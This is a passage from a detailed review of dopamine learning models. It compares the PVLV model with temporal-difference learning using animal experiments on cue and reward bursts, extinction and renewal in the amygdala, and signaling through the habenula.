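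A TD learner could produce a full burst only if the value of 0.43 decayed to zero during the delay, perhaps because the animal lost track of the tone. The decay would produce a negative error, but it would be spread over several seconds and hard to see because dopamine cells fire so slowly at rest. PVLV does not need this decay, because blurred timing signals would weaken PVi but not LVe.

### How fast each burst changes

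Two experiments in mice tracked dopamine responses through learning and differed on whether the response to the reward or the response to the cue changed first. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the ventral striatum's dopamine response to predicted water fell within a single session, while the response to the odor that predicted it took weeks to grow. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, the cue response grew steadily, but the reward response did not fall significantly. It averaged 0.82 (in units of the signal's standard deviation) over the first 100 trials and 1.16 over trials 700 to 800.

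A simple TD model fits neither order, because in it the reward response falls as the cue response grows. PVLV can fit both by giving PVi and LVe different learning rates, so neither result tests it strongly. However, the 2007 model needs LVe to learn slightly faster than PVi for extinction to work, which would not fit the mice whose reward response fell weeks before their cue response grew.

*Mobilization of endocannabinoids by midbrain dopamine neurons* reports that deleting an enzyme from the dopamine neurons of mice prevented both changes. The burst at the earliest cue never grew and the burst at the reward never shrank, although a later cue still gained its burst normally. This fits a single error that fails to move. It could also fit two systems, since both have to act through the same dopamine neurons.

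### What the cue is worth

Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz showed another difference between the two bursts in 2005. After training on uncertain rewards, the response to the cue reflected the average reward to come, while the response to the reward adjusted to the range or variance of the possible outcomes.

A plain TD model correctly predicts the response to the cue but not the response to the reward. If one cue brings either no juice or one drop, with equal chances, a reward produces an error of 0.5. If another cue brings either nothing or ten drops, also with equal chances, the error is 5. The model therefore predicts a response to the reward that is ten times bigger, with no adjustment for range. A TD model could correct this by dividing each error by the usual spread of outcomes, without a second value system. The 2007 PVLV equations have the same fault, since δPV is also a plain subtraction.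 The experiment shows that something different happens at the cue and at the reward, but PVLV does not explain what.

TD learning and PVLV differ more clearly when several rewards follow one cue. TD learning adds the rewards up, so with γ = 1 a tone followed by two drops of juice has a value of 2. In PVLV, LVe moves towards the size of the reward present at each moment of learning. If the tone stays on through both drops, LVe moves towards 1 each time and ends at 1, as it would with five drops. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which monkeys' dopamine cells tracked the sum of several future rewards minus the prediction of that sum, closely matching the TD error. The 2007 version of PVLV could not reproduce this.

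### Unpredictable delays

O'Reilly and colleagues used unreliable timing to compare the two theories directly. They point out that a dog learns that the jingle of a leash means a walk, even if its owner first goes to the bathroom, turns off the television and checks e-mail. Only a few experiments had varied the delay between cue and reward, and in those, animals learned as well as they did with a fixed delay.

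TD(0) learns slowly over long delays because value has to move back through every step between the juice and the tone. Suppose the juice comes 12 steps after the tone starts and the learning rate is 0.1. TD(0) gives the tone no value until trial 12, and then only 0.1¹², or a trillionth of a drop. On the first trial, TD(0.9) gives the tone a value of about 0.03, and LVe gives it 0.1.

In the 2007 simulation, O'Reilly and colleagues placed a random number of irrelevant stimuli, up to 3, 6 or 12, between the cue and the reward. They also varied the chance of reward from 10% to 100%. They compared PVLV with a TD(0) network that had a timing signal counting up from the cue, and tried a range of discount factors and learning rates for the TD network. The TD network learned when rewards were likely and delays short, but it no longer produced a reliable burst at the cue as rewards became rarer and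 delays longer. PVLV still did so with a 10% chance of reward and up to 12 intervening stimuli. PVLV also did better on a simplified working memory task, in which an early cue determined which of two later stimuli would bring reward.

The researchers did not test TD(λ), so the comparison is narrower than it looks. They argued that a long trace would blur the onset of the cue together with the noise, and that the best λ would change with the delay. They also wrote that they were not claiming every version of TD would fail.

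One version of temporal-difference learning can cope with distracting events by learning about hidden states. The animal doesn't see which stage of the task it is in, so it forms a belief state, which is an estimate of how likely each stage is given what has happened. If it treats the whole wait between the tone and the juice as one stage, there is only one step between them. An error at the juice then changes the value of the wait directly, and the next tone causes a burst, however many distracting events occur in between. This version still keeps the total at 1, so it does not solve the problem of long delays.

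### Does the burst move backwards?

In 2007, O'Reilly and colleagues treated the lack of a dopamine burst moving back through the delay between cue and reward as evidence for PVLV. They gave this little weight because TD(λ) with a high λ also predicts almost no moving burst, and they noted that the question was still disputed.

There was already indirect evidence that prediction errors move back towards the cue, as TD predicts. In some experiments with uncertain rewards, dopamine activity rose gradually towards the time of the reward, which the experimenters interpreted as a signal of uncertainty. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, attributed the rise to these moving errors. If juice follows a cue half the time, each trial ends in a positive or a negative error, and TD carries part of it back towards the cue on later trials. The errors should cancel on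 average, but a dopamine cell's resting rate is so low that its firing cannot drop far enough to represent the negative ones in full. Activity averaged over many trials therefore rises towards the time of the reward.

Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, then found the moving burst in mice, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in the release of dopamine in the ventral striatum. An earlier preprint by Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, gives the details. Seven untrained mice smelled an odor for one second and got a drop of water two seconds after it ended. On each trial, the team used a fluorescent sensor to measure when dopamine peaked before the water. Early in training the peak came late in the wait, and it moved towards the odor by about 4 milliseconds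 per trial while the mice were learning. At that rate, a two-second shift takes about 500 trials.

All seven mice showed the shift. In trained mice, it was faster when an odor that had predicted nothing or an air puff began to predict water. Movement does not explain the shift, because the mice started licking after the dopamine peak and their lick timing did not change consistently.

Responses to a completely new odor were harder to interpret. Trained mice responded to it at once with a small burst, probably because it resembled odors they already knew, and a second burst, after the first, moved earlier in time. Looking only for the largest peak could miss this shift. Amo and colleagues also found that their slow sensor made the shift easier to see. In their simulation, TD(λ) produced only a tiny moving bump, which the sensor enlarged by adding it up over time. The sensor did not create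 a shift when the simulated animal learned only from final outcomes. The recordings average over many cells, so they do not show whether any single cell's burst moves.

This is a setback for PVLV. Its 2007 rule for LVe learns only when reward is present or expected, so the model behaves like the simulated learner that showed no shift. Blurred timing signals might give LVe a burst just before the juice, but LVe does not learn from its own bursts, so the burst would not move another two seconds earlier. The learning rule in the 2020 model is more flexible because the amygdala learns from bursts that follow a cue. If the amygdala received a series of timing signals, it might move a burst back step by step. But in that model the amygdala responds mainly to sights and sounds, and the OFC, rather than TD's chain, holds the expectation of juice during the wait.

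The setback does not undermine the evidence from long delays. The response to water also shrank in these mice, but it did not disappear. Amo and colleagues attributed the remaining response to uncertainty about when the water would come.

### A single circuit for both bursts

An experiment on the ventral striatum challenges PVLV more directly. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) engineered mice so that light activated the dopamine fibers in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. They used this light in place of a reward and gave an odor before it on most trials. Over training, dopamine cells began to respond to the odor, their activity began to dip when the light did not come, and they responded less to the light when it was expected. The learned responses were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected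 drop of water.

Stimulating the dopamine fibers had strengthened the odor response of one type of accumbens neuron, those with the D1 dopamine receptor. Campbell and colleagues then stimulated these neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine cells fired when the stimulation started and dipped when it stopped, and they responded to rising and falling patterns roughly as a TD error would. Increases in D1 activity quickly raised dopamine, and a slower effect lowered it again. The balance of these two effects gave a discount factor of about 0.53 per second, though another group estimated about 0.9 with a different method.

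In another experiment, mice learned that an odor predicted real water, and the researchers silenced the lateral accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to predicted water rose sharply, the response to unpredicted water did not, and the response to the odor fell. The first two effects fit PVLV, in which the ventral striatum cancels the burst at an expected reward. The third does not fit the 2007 model, in which the amygdala drives the burst at the cue and the only ventral striatum cells that affect that burst, LVi, reduce it. Silencing those cells should make the burst bigger.

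However, the drug silenced every cell in the area, and the burst at the odor shrank but did not disappear. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the amygdala matters more for first learning to respond to an important cue, while the accumbens refines the estimate of its value. If so, two areas contribute to the burst at the cue and one of them also cancels the burst at the reward, an arrangement that falls between PVLV and a single system.

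### Learning backwards from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong and colleagues rejected the error signal that PVLV and TD share and proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its likely causes. A TD learner estimates how often juice follows a tone, while a retrospective learner estimates how often the tone came before the juice. If every drop of juice follows a tone but only one tone in ten brings juice, the TD estimate is 10% and the retrospective estimate is 100%. The team ran eight tests to distinguish the theories and reported that each one favored theirs in every animal. Later papers call the model ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

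In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for which the rival theories made different predictions. Mice learned that water followed odor A 75% of the time. One group then got extra water without warning, so that only half of its rewards followed odor A. Another group got the same extra water after a new odor, C, so the share of its rewards that followed odor A fell by the same amount.

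The mice did not respond as if it had. Those that got unannounced water licked less after odor A, and their dopamine response to it fell. Those that got water after odor C kept licking, and their dopamine response fell less.

Extra water between trials shrinks the dopamine burst at odor A, but less so when odor C announces the water. TD learning can explain this if the animal also assigns a value to the time between trials. The burst is the value just after odor A minus the value just before it. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, which shrinks this difference. When odor C announces the water, the value of waiting rises less.

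But TD made this prediction only when the researchers divided the task into states in a particular way. A standard model with no states between trials predicted no change in either group, and a model that tracked the time between trials perfectly predicted a fall in both. To answer the charge that they had hand-picked the states, the researchers used TD errors to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. The networks developed similar states on their own. A commentary in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), describes the results as reaffirming TD against its recent challengers.

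The experiment is hard for PVLV to explain too. The closest PVLV comes to representing the value of waiting is to treat the room as a cue that competes with odor A to predict water. But LVe learns nothing during the uneventful periods between trials, because the filter that permits learning is off, so it would have trouble learning that the room alone usually brings no water.

### Dopamine ramps

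When mice run towards a place where they know there is water, dopamine in the ventral striatum often rises until they arrive. A prediction error signal should not keep rising like this once the mice have learned the route, because nothing surprising is happening.

Mikhael and colleagues explained dopamine ramps as a by-product of learning when the animal is unsure of its position but sensory feedback keeps correcting it. They predicted that dopamine would rise and then fall if feedback became less reliable on the way, and they found this pattern in mice running through a virtual corridor.

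Luke Priestley and Thomas Akam, in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, use two learning processes. A slow one in the basal ganglia stores a value for each place. A fast one, probably in the frontal cortex, works out values from a map of the route. The error compares a mixture of the two with the slow value alone:

δ = r + γ V_mix(next) − V_slow(now)

Suppose a mouse runs through places A, B and C to a drop of water worth 1, with γ = 0.8. The map gives the places values of 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The slow process has learned nothing yet, so an equal mixture of the two halves those values. The errors on reaching A, B and C then ramp up from 0.26 to 0.32 to 0.40. Once the slow values match the map, the errors are zero. Ramps in real mice also fade after long training on a fixed route and return when the rewards move.

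Petrova (2026), in *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps*, lists several simplifications in the model. The mixture is fixed, the mouse already knows the distances, and the task ends at a single goal. The paper's reviewers raised a more basic objection, that Kim and colleagues had already shown that ordinary TD learning can produce ramps without a second system if the model represents the animal's position in the right way.

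Even if Priestley and Akam are right, their two processes differ from PVLV's. Their processes both estimate the value of the same future reward and feed one TD error, whereas PVLV has one system for the cue and another for the reward. Evidence for a map in the frontal cortex would not show that the amygdala and the ventral striatum learn separately.

### Experiments that could decide between them

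The clearest test would be to silence the central nucleus of the amygdala in a trained animal and record its dopamine cells. O'Reilly and colleagues proposed a version of this test in 2007, using permanent damage. Under PVLV, the burst at the tone should disappear while expected juice still produces little response, because PVi uses timing signals and does not need the amygdala. If one value signal produces both the burst at the tone and the weak response to expected juice, losing it should shrink the burst at the tone and bring back the burst at the juice, as silencing the accumbens did. A repeat of the accumbens experiment would need to silence patch and matrix cells separately, since they have different roles in PVLV.

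Long delays allow a test that does not require interfering with the brain. An experimenter could train an animal with a cue and a reward eight or more seconds apart until both cause large bursts, then compare the combined size of the bursts with the response to an unexpected reward. If the total is larger, a TD model needs a negative error during the delay. Recordings of single cells over many trials could show whether firing drops slightly during the delay, and whether the burst in individual cells moves earlier in time during learning.

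## Acquisition and extinction in the amygdala

When a monkey learns that a tone is followed by juice, it starts to lick when it hears the tone. Psychologists call this learning acquisition. If an experimenter then keeps playing the tone without giving juice, the monkey eventually stops licking in response to it. This is called extinction.

Extinction differs from forgetting, in which a memory fades with time even if the monkey never hears the tone. It is harder to distinguish from unlearning, in which the trials without juice erase the original link. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats extinction as unlearning, which would return the monkey to its state before training. The 2007 version of PVLV treated extinction in LVe the same way, but Mollick and colleagues dropped this assumption in the 2020 model because an extinguished response can return in several ways. In their model, some amygdala cells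 learn to signal that juice is coming and others learn to signal that it has stopped, and the balance between them determines the dopamine burst at the tone.

### Evidence that the first learning survives

In spontaneous recovery, an animal that has stopped responding to a tone by the end of an extinction session responds again the next day, though more weakly. The recovery gets weaker with each further extinction session. Forgetting the tone could not strengthen the response overnight, so if forgetting explains the recovery, the animal must have forgotten the extinction and stored it separately from the original learning.

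In reinstatement, the experimenter continues extinction training until even spontaneous recovery has almost disappeared, then gives the animal some juice without the tone. The next time the tone sounds, the animal responds, often strongly, even though it learned nothing new about the tone from the free juice.

Animals also tend to relearn faster after extinction than they first learned, an effect called rapid reacquisition. Ricker and Bouton showed this in 1996 with rats that learned to visit a food tray. Relearning is not always faster, however. It tends to be fast after long original training and slow after long extinction.

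The most informative effect is renewal, in which an extinguished response returns because the animal is in a different place. Experimenters use letters to label the rooms for training, extinction and test, in that order.

| Order | Training | Extinction | Test | Response at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | Room A | Room B | Room B | Stays low |
| ABA | Room A | Room B | Room A | Returns, usually most strongly |
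| ABC | Room A | Room B | Room C | Returns |
| AAB | Room A | Room A | Room B | Returns, usually most weakly |

The extinguished response comes back whenever the test room differs from the extinction room, whether the test room is the one where the animal learned the response or one it has never seen.

A simpler explanation is that the room is one more cue in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Suppose the tone and room A gain strength at the same rate and each reach 0.5 by the end of training, so together they predict one drop. During extinction in room B, the tone and room B lose strength equally until their sum is zero, which leaves the tone at 0.25 and room B at −0.25. The tone then predicts 0.25 of a drop in a new room and, together with room A, 0.75 in the old one. The rule thus correctly predicts that ABA renewal is stronger than ABC renewal.

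But the explanation fails for AAB renewal. If extinction takes place in room A, the associative strengths of the tone and the room both fall from 0.5 to zero, so the tone should have no effect in room B. Animals still respond to it there. To explain this, a theory needs a memory of extinction that has little effect outside the room where it formed.

### Opponent pathways and dopamine receptors

The two groups of amygdala cells form opponent pathways. Both receive the same dopamine signal but need to learn from it in opposite directions.

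The model relies on a difference between two classes of dopamine receptor, the proteins through which dopamine acts on a cell. In the striatum, bursts of dopamine strengthen recently active connections onto cells with mostly D1 receptors, and dips strengthen connections onto cells with mostly D2 receptors. Mollick and colleagues apply the same principle to the amygdala.

| Outcome | Cells that learn it is coming | Cells that learn it is not |
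|---|---|---|
| Reward | D1, strengthened by bursts | D2, strengthened by dips |
| Punishment | D2, strengthened by dips | D1, strengthened by bursts |

The receptors' roles reverse for punishment because a shock usually makes dopamine cells pause, while the absence of an expected shock is a better outcome than predicted and can cause a small burst.

The learning rule described earlier for the 2020 model changes a connection according to the difference between a cell's current activity, y*, and its activity on the previous step. Dopamine affects learning partly by changing y*:

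y* = g(η + γ f(δ) y)

Here η is the excitatory input to the cell, γ is a gain, and g converts the total into activity. For D1 cells, f(δ) is positive during a burst and negative during a dip, and these signs are reversed for D2 cells. Because the dopamine term is multiplied by the cell's activity, y, dopamine has no effect on silent cells.

Suppose a D2 cell has an activity of 0.2, the gain is 1 and g leaves its input unchanged. A dip of −1 raises the activity to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The learning rule multiplies this rise of 0.2 by 1 + |δ|, which is 2, so the connection from an active input grows by 0.4 times the learning rate. A burst of 1 would lower the cell's activity to zero and weaken the connection by the same amount.

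Some experiments support this arrangement. Blocking D2 receptors in the basolateral amygdala impairs learning to fear a cue, and blocking D1 receptors in the amygdala makes a cocaine-associated cue less able to bring back animals' earlier responses. Neither result shows D2 cells learning that a reward has stopped, which the model's explanation of extinction with juice depends on. Mollick and colleagues call the evidence for the full scheme circumstantial.

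### From the tone to the dopamine cells

The model divides the amygdala into two main parts. The basolateral amygdala takes in information from the senses and the cortex, and its structure resembles that of the cortex. The central nucleus sends commands to the brainstem, and its lateral part resembles the striatum.

In the basolateral amygdala, juice activates acquisition cells from the start, and a tone paired with juice gradually comes to activate them too. Each of four rewards and four punishments has its own cells, so a tone can predict water without predicting food.

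The extinction cells beside the acquisition cells receive information about context. Each context input represents one cue in one room, so what an extinction cell learns from the input for a tone in room B does not apply to the tone in another room or to a light in room B. When extinction cells fire, they inhibit the acquisition cells.

The basolateral acquisition and extinction cells both send signals to the lateral part of the central nucleus, where On cells represent evidence that an outcome is coming and Off cells represent evidence that it is not. On and Off cells inhibit each other. On cells also receive the tone and the juice directly, so they can learn a simple association without the basolateral amygdala. Off cells receive no direct context input and depend on the basolateral extinction cells.

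The medial part of the central nucleus is the output stage. In the brain, the lateral part holds the medial part in check until inhibition lifts. The model simplifies this to a subtraction, On minus Off, for each reward and adds up the results:

S = Σ (On − Off)

The sum goes to the pedunculopontine nucleus, which passes only increases on to the dopamine cells:

burst = max(0, S(t) − S(t−1))

If the tone raises On activity to 0.9 and Off activity to 0.1, their difference S jumps from 0 to 0.8 and the burst is 0.8. If extinction changes those values to 0.5 and 0.4, the burst is only 0.1, although the On cells are still fairly active.

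The subtraction also helps the model handle unreliable cues, which the threshold in the 2007 model handled poorly. In the online version of the simulation, O'Reilly and colleagues pair one cue with reward every time and another half the time. The dopamine bursts at the two cues first grow at a similar rate, because the network has to expect a reward before a missing one can cause a dip. As the dips train the extinction cells, the burst at the unreliable cue settles at about half the size of the other, as in recordings from trained monkeys. The model also predicts that dopamine cells overvalue an unreliable cue early in training.

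### Learning from something that does not happen

It is difficult for a monkey to learn from the absence of expected juice because the absence does not activate any sensory cells. On the same trial, the monkey also receives no raisins, no shock and none of countless other things, but it should learn only that the juice has stopped.

The first problem is fairly simple to solve, because dopamine dips when the expected juice doesn't arrive, and the extinction cells can learn from that dip.

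The model uses permissive connections to limit extinction learning to the relevant outcome. Each acquisition cell connects to the extinction cells for the same outcome and puts them into an "up state", in which they can learn. Without this input, an extinction cell learns nothing, however large the dopamine dip. A tone that has been paired with juice activates the acquisition cells for juice, so only the extinction cells for juice learn, and not those for raisins or shocks.

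This works when the monkey expects only one outcome. If the tone predicts both juice and raisins, and only the raisins stop, both sets of extinction cells can learn. The dopamine dip does not indicate which reward was missing, so the monkey might also lose some of its expectation of juice. The permissive connections rule out outcomes that the monkey never expected, but something else has to distinguish between the ones it did expect.

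### A renewal simulation step by step

O'Reilly and colleagues' online simulation of ABA renewal begins with 25 blocks of training in room A, where every trial pairs a tone with reward. The reward excites the acquisition cells and causes a dopamine burst. Together, this excitation and the burst strengthen the tone's connections to the acquisition cells and to the On cells in the central nucleus. By the end of this phase, the tone causes a large burst.

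The network then moves to room B. The context units for room B replace those for room A and the juice never comes, but the rest of the input stays the same. On the first trial, the extinction cells have learned nothing about room B, so the tone still causes a large dopamine burst. When the juice doesn't arrive, dopamine dips, which strengthens the connections from the room B input to the extinction cells for juice. After many trials, these cells respond strongly enough to the tone in room B to suppress the acquisition cells, and the burst at the tone disappears. The dip also fades because the network no longer predicts juice.

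When the simulation finally presents the tone once in each room, without juice, the tone causes a much larger burst in room A than in room B. The room A input never learned to excite the extinction cells, so nothing suppresses the original association. In Mollick and colleagues' simulations, the same wiring also produces ABC and AAB renewal, since the input for the test room has not learned to excite the extinction cells in either case.

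O'Reilly and colleagues point out that in a separate simulation of extinction without a change of room, the tone's connections to the acquisition and On cells are still strong at the end. The learning rule alone does not guarantee this, because it weakens connections when activity falls, and a dopamine dip lowers the activity of D1 cells. The first few trials should therefore cause some unlearning. Inhibition from the extinction cells then limits further unlearning, because once an acquisition cell is nearly silent, its activity hardly changes when the juice fails to arrive, so its connections hardly change either.

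In the model, the tone can cause a small dopamine dip after extinction, because D2 matrix cells in the ventral striatum learn to associate the tone with missing juice and excite the lateral habenula. Pan and co-authors reported in 2008 that some dopamine cells pause at an extinguished cue, others still burst, and some burst and then pause.

However, the matrix cells receive the tone without any information about the room. With this wiring, the tone should still excite the habenula in room A, making the renewed burst smaller than the original. Recording from the same dopamine cells before extinction and during renewal would test this.

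Temporal-difference (TD) learning can also produce renewal. In 2007, Redish and co-authors proposed a model that creates a second copy of a situation when an expected reward repeatedly does not arrive. The model associates the absence of reward with the new copy and leaves the value of the original unchanged. Mollick and colleagues regard their separate inputs to acquisition and extinction cells as a biological version of this idea. Renewal is therefore evidence against simple unlearning but does not favor PVLV over TD.

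### Recovery effects the model explains less well

Mollick and colleagues reproduce rapid reacquisition mainly by letting the connections to the extinction cells weaken quickly when juice returns. This shows that the circuit can relearn quickly, but the speed comes from a learning rate they chose. Mutual inhibition also helps, because a small shift in favor of the acquisition cells suppresses the extinction cells, which makes the shift larger.

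The model has more trouble explaining why long extinction slows relearning. Once the tone no longer predicts juice in the network, omitting the juice causes no dopamine dip. The extinction cells can also learn little, because the acquisition cells that enable their learning are suppressed. Further extinction trials should therefore have almost no effect.

The model also does not explain why renewal is usually strongest in the original room. Mollick and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus slowly strengthens a link between that room and the acquisition cells, which would add some support for the response there, but they left this link out of the simulation.

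They did not simulate spontaneous recovery either. They suggest that the animal's internal state changes overnight, so the next day acts as a new context. In the model, the inputs that learned about extinction would then no longer be fully active. They also suggest that some of the changes at the synapses are temporary.

Their explanation of reinstatement is more speculative. Free juice might bring back a representation of juice as a goal in the orbitofrontal cortex, and this could remind the animal of the original training. But a day or more can pass before the animal hears the tone again, which is a long time to hold a goal in mind. Reinstatement also requires the free juice and the later test to take place in the same room, so the animal may instead learn to associate the room with juice. The paper's general discussion lists reinstatement among the effects that the simulations explain,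 but the authors did not simulate it.

Partial reinforcement poses a different problem for the model. Animals that got juice on only some trials usually take longer to stop responding than animals that got it every time. In the model, a tone that was only sometimes followed by juice starts extinction with a smaller burst and with extinction cells that have already learned something, so extinction should, if anything, be faster. Mollick and colleagues think the effect depends on the cortex working out whether the situation has changed, which their model does not include.

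### Recordings and lesions in the amygdala

Herry and co-authors provided the main evidence for separate acquisition and extinction cells in 2008. They recorded from the basolateral amygdala while animals learned to fear a cue and then stopped fearing it. Some neurons began to respond to the cue during fear learning, while others responded increasingly during extinction, when the expected punishment did not come. The two types are mixed together, so removing the whole area cannot separate their roles.

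Only the extinction cells received connections from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. The model's context inputs are based on this finding. Surprisingly, the hippocampus, which many researchers associate with memory for places, connected only to the acquisition cells. Mollick and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus must provide different kinds of information about context.

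Lesion studies conflict on whether renewal depends on the hippocampus. Ji and Maren found that hippocampal damage prevented ABA and AAB renewal, but other groups found normal ABA renewal after similar damage. All of these studies targeted the dorsal hippocampus, while the inputs Herry and co-authors traced came from the ventral hippocampus.

Ciocchi and co-authors reported in 2010 that separate cells in the lateral central nucleus represent the presence and absence of punishment, as On and Off cells should. Zimmerman and Maren found that blocking NMDA receptors, which many synapses need for learning, prevented extinction of fear in rats when they did it in the basolateral amygdala but not in the central nucleus. This fits a model in which Off cells depend on the basolateral amygdala for information about extinction.

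But Herry and co-authors also found that extinction can persist while a drug silences the basolateral amygdala. In the model, the old response should come back, because silencing this region would cut off the extinction signal to the Off cells while the tone could still reach the On cells directly. Mollick and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex also learns the extinction and signals it directly to the central nucleus, but they have not added this route to the model.

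More recent work on reward supports part of the model's account of acquisition. *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making* (Wassum, 2022) reviews evidence that basolateral neurons respond strongly when a reward arrives during a cue, and that animals need this activity to link the cue to that particular reward. After training, the cue alone activates the area. The model's acquisition cells behave the same way.

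Damage to the basolateral amygdala has little effect on whether an animal approaches a cue for reward, but it severely disrupts learned fear. The first result fits the direct route from the tone to the On cells, though another possible explanation, from Wassum, is that animals can fall back on habits that do not involve a specific outcome. The second result is harder for the model to explain because its central nucleus has the same direct route for punishment. If that route is enough to preserve learning about juice, it should also preserve much of the learning about shock.

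Wassum also describes evidence that animals need a pathway from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to the basolateral amygdala to learn which reward a cue predicts. The acquisition cells in the 2020 model have no such input and learn this from the cue and the reward alone.

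## What happens when an expected reward does not arrive

Once a monkey has learned that juice comes two seconds after a tone, its dopamine cells keep firing at their steady rate if the juice arrives and briefly pause if it doesn't. The 2007 version of PVLV produced both results with one subtraction, the reward received minus the reward expected.

A real dopamine cell would need one input to cancel the excitation when the expected juice arrives, and a different input to push its firing below the resting rate when the juice does not arrive. Mollick and colleagues therefore gave the patch cells of the ventral striatum two routes to the dopamine cells in their model.

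### Two routes from the patch cells

The direct route cancels bursts. Patch cells with D1 receptors send inhibitory fibres straight to the dopamine cells. In the model, this inhibition is shunting, so it can cancel incoming excitation but can't push the dopamine cells below their resting rate.

The indirect route causes pauses in dopamine firing through several relays. Unusual cells at the edges of the pallidum, an output structure of the basal ganglia, fire 50 to 70 times a second and excite the lateral habenula, whose own cells fire 20 to 30 times a second at rest. The habenula's cells are also excitatory, so they silence dopamine cells through an inhibitory relay. This is mainly the rostromedial tegmental nucleus (RMTg), a tiny group of cells between the habenula and the VTA.

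Leaving out punishment and scaling factors, the model's calculation at the time of the juice is short. If R is the reward received and P is the reward the patch cells expect, the change in habenula activity is

H = P − R

and the dopamine response is

δ = max(0, R − P) − max(0, H)

The first term is what remains of the burst after the direct route has acted, and the second is the dip from the habenula. Together they always equal R − P, so in an intact animal the result is the same as with the old subtraction. The results differ if one route is missing. Without the habenula, the second term disappears, so dopamine cells should show no dip when a reward is omitted, but still no burst when an expected reward arrives. Without the direct fibres, an expected reward should cause a full burst, and an omitted reward should still cause a dip.

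Timing is the main reason for having two routes. Inhibition has to reach the dopamine cells slightly before the reward signal does, or it will miss the start of the burst. Starting early does little harm, because shunting inhibition has almost no effect when there is no excitation to cancel. But the habenula can't signal a missing reward until the reward is late, because otherwise dopamine would dip before every reward.

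Recordings are consistent with this difference. The earlier juice arrives, the bigger the dopamine burst it causes, which suggests that the inhibition builds up gradually before the usual time. Dopamine cells also slow very slightly before an expected reward. Habenula activity, by contrast, rises abruptly after an omission, with no sign of an earlier build-up, and the pauses in dopamine firing begin later than bursts do.

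However, the simulation doesn't include this difference in timing. It runs in steps of 100 milliseconds, and the patch cells send the same signal down both routes on the same step. If that signal built up gradually, say to 0.5 on the step before the juice, the equations would give H = 0.5 and a dip of 0.5 before every expected reward. Mollick and colleagues suggest that the pallidum sharpens the timing of the habenula signal, but didn't simulate this.

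The wiring is also uncertain. Patch cells are inhibitory, so if they connected directly to the pallidal cells that excite the habenula, they would reduce habenula activity, when the model needs them to increase it. The model therefore assumes that a step in between reverses the effect. When Hong and Hikosaka stimulated many sites in the striatum in 2013, some sites excited the habenula, some inhibited it and some had no effect, in no clear pattern.

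### Evidence from the habenula

Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka published the main recordings in 2007. Their monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side brought a reward, and the experimenters switched the rewarded side from time to time. Many habenula cells fired more when the target appeared on the unrewarded side and less when it appeared on the rewarded side. Dopamine cells did the reverse, and both kinds of cell changed their responses after a switch. On unrewarded trials, habenula firing began to rise before dopamine firing began to fall. Weak electrical stimulation of the habenula also strongly inhibited dopamine cells.

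Mollick and colleagues draw on another part of the same recordings, in which habenula activity stayed flat when a predicted reward arrived and rose briefly when one was omitted. If the habenula were cancelling the dopamine burst at a predicted reward, its activity should have risen then too, so some other source of inhibition must cancel it. The direct fibres from patch cells are the obvious candidate, though the habenula recordings can't show which cells are responsible.

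In the model, habenula activity stays flat because the juice inhibits the habenula while the patch cells excite it. The patch cells' activity was weaker than the juice signal, so the researchers multiplied the patch input by 1.7 to roughly balance the two. The simulation therefore shows that the circuit can keep habenula activity flat, but not that it would do so without tuning.

In 2009, Matsumoto and Hikosaka used juice in one set of trials and unpleasant puffs of air in another. Habenula cells fired most for the worst cue in each set, which predicted no juice in the first and an air puff in the second. To match this result, the model keeps rewards and punishments in separate pathways until they reach the habenula, which responds in the same way to a missing reward and a punishment.

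Stimulation experiments in rats support the link between the habenula and dopamine. When Ji and Shepard stimulated the habenula in 2007, only 2 of 103 dopamine cells fired more. Some dopamine cells elsewhere in the midbrain burst in response to punishment, and a few direct fibres from the habenula might explain these bursts.

These experiments show that the habenula can stop dopamine cells from firing and becomes active at the right moment, but not that dopamine cells need it to pause. Mollick and colleagues make the stronger claim that the habenula may be the only source of pauses of any kind.

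In 2015, Ju Tian and Naoshige Uchida tested whether the habenula is necessary for the dips in dopamine cell firing when an expected reward is omitted. They destroyed the habenula in mice and recorded from dopamine cells. The dips became much smaller, as PVLV predicts. But the cells still paused when the mice received an air puff, so the habenula can't be the only source of pauses.

The RMTg also receives some fibres from the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem area that responds to painful and unpleasant events, so an air puff could silence dopamine cells without involving the habenula. Mollick and colleagues describe this connection, but their model merges the habenula and the RMTg into a single layer, so it can't simulate losing one while keeping the other.

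The ventral striatum might also cause dips without the habenula's late signal. In the 2025 experiment by Campbell and colleagues, dopamine cell activity dipped when the researchers stopped stimulating D1 neurons in the accumbens. If those neurons encode the expected value of the juice, their activity should fall when the juice fails to come, and that fall could cause a dip. Temporal-difference (TD) learning explains omission this way. This explanation doesn't specify how the signal reaches the dopamine cells, and the habenula could still be one of the relays.

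### A reward that comes half the time

The online simulation by O'Reilly and colleagues compares a reliable cue with one rewarded half the time, and it shows both routes operating. The burst at the unreliable cue settles at about 0.5. The equations above give the following results at the time of the reward.

| Cue | Outcome | R | P | Habenula (H) | Dopamine (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
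| Always rewarded | No reward | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rewarded half the time | Reward | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rewarded half the time | No reward | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

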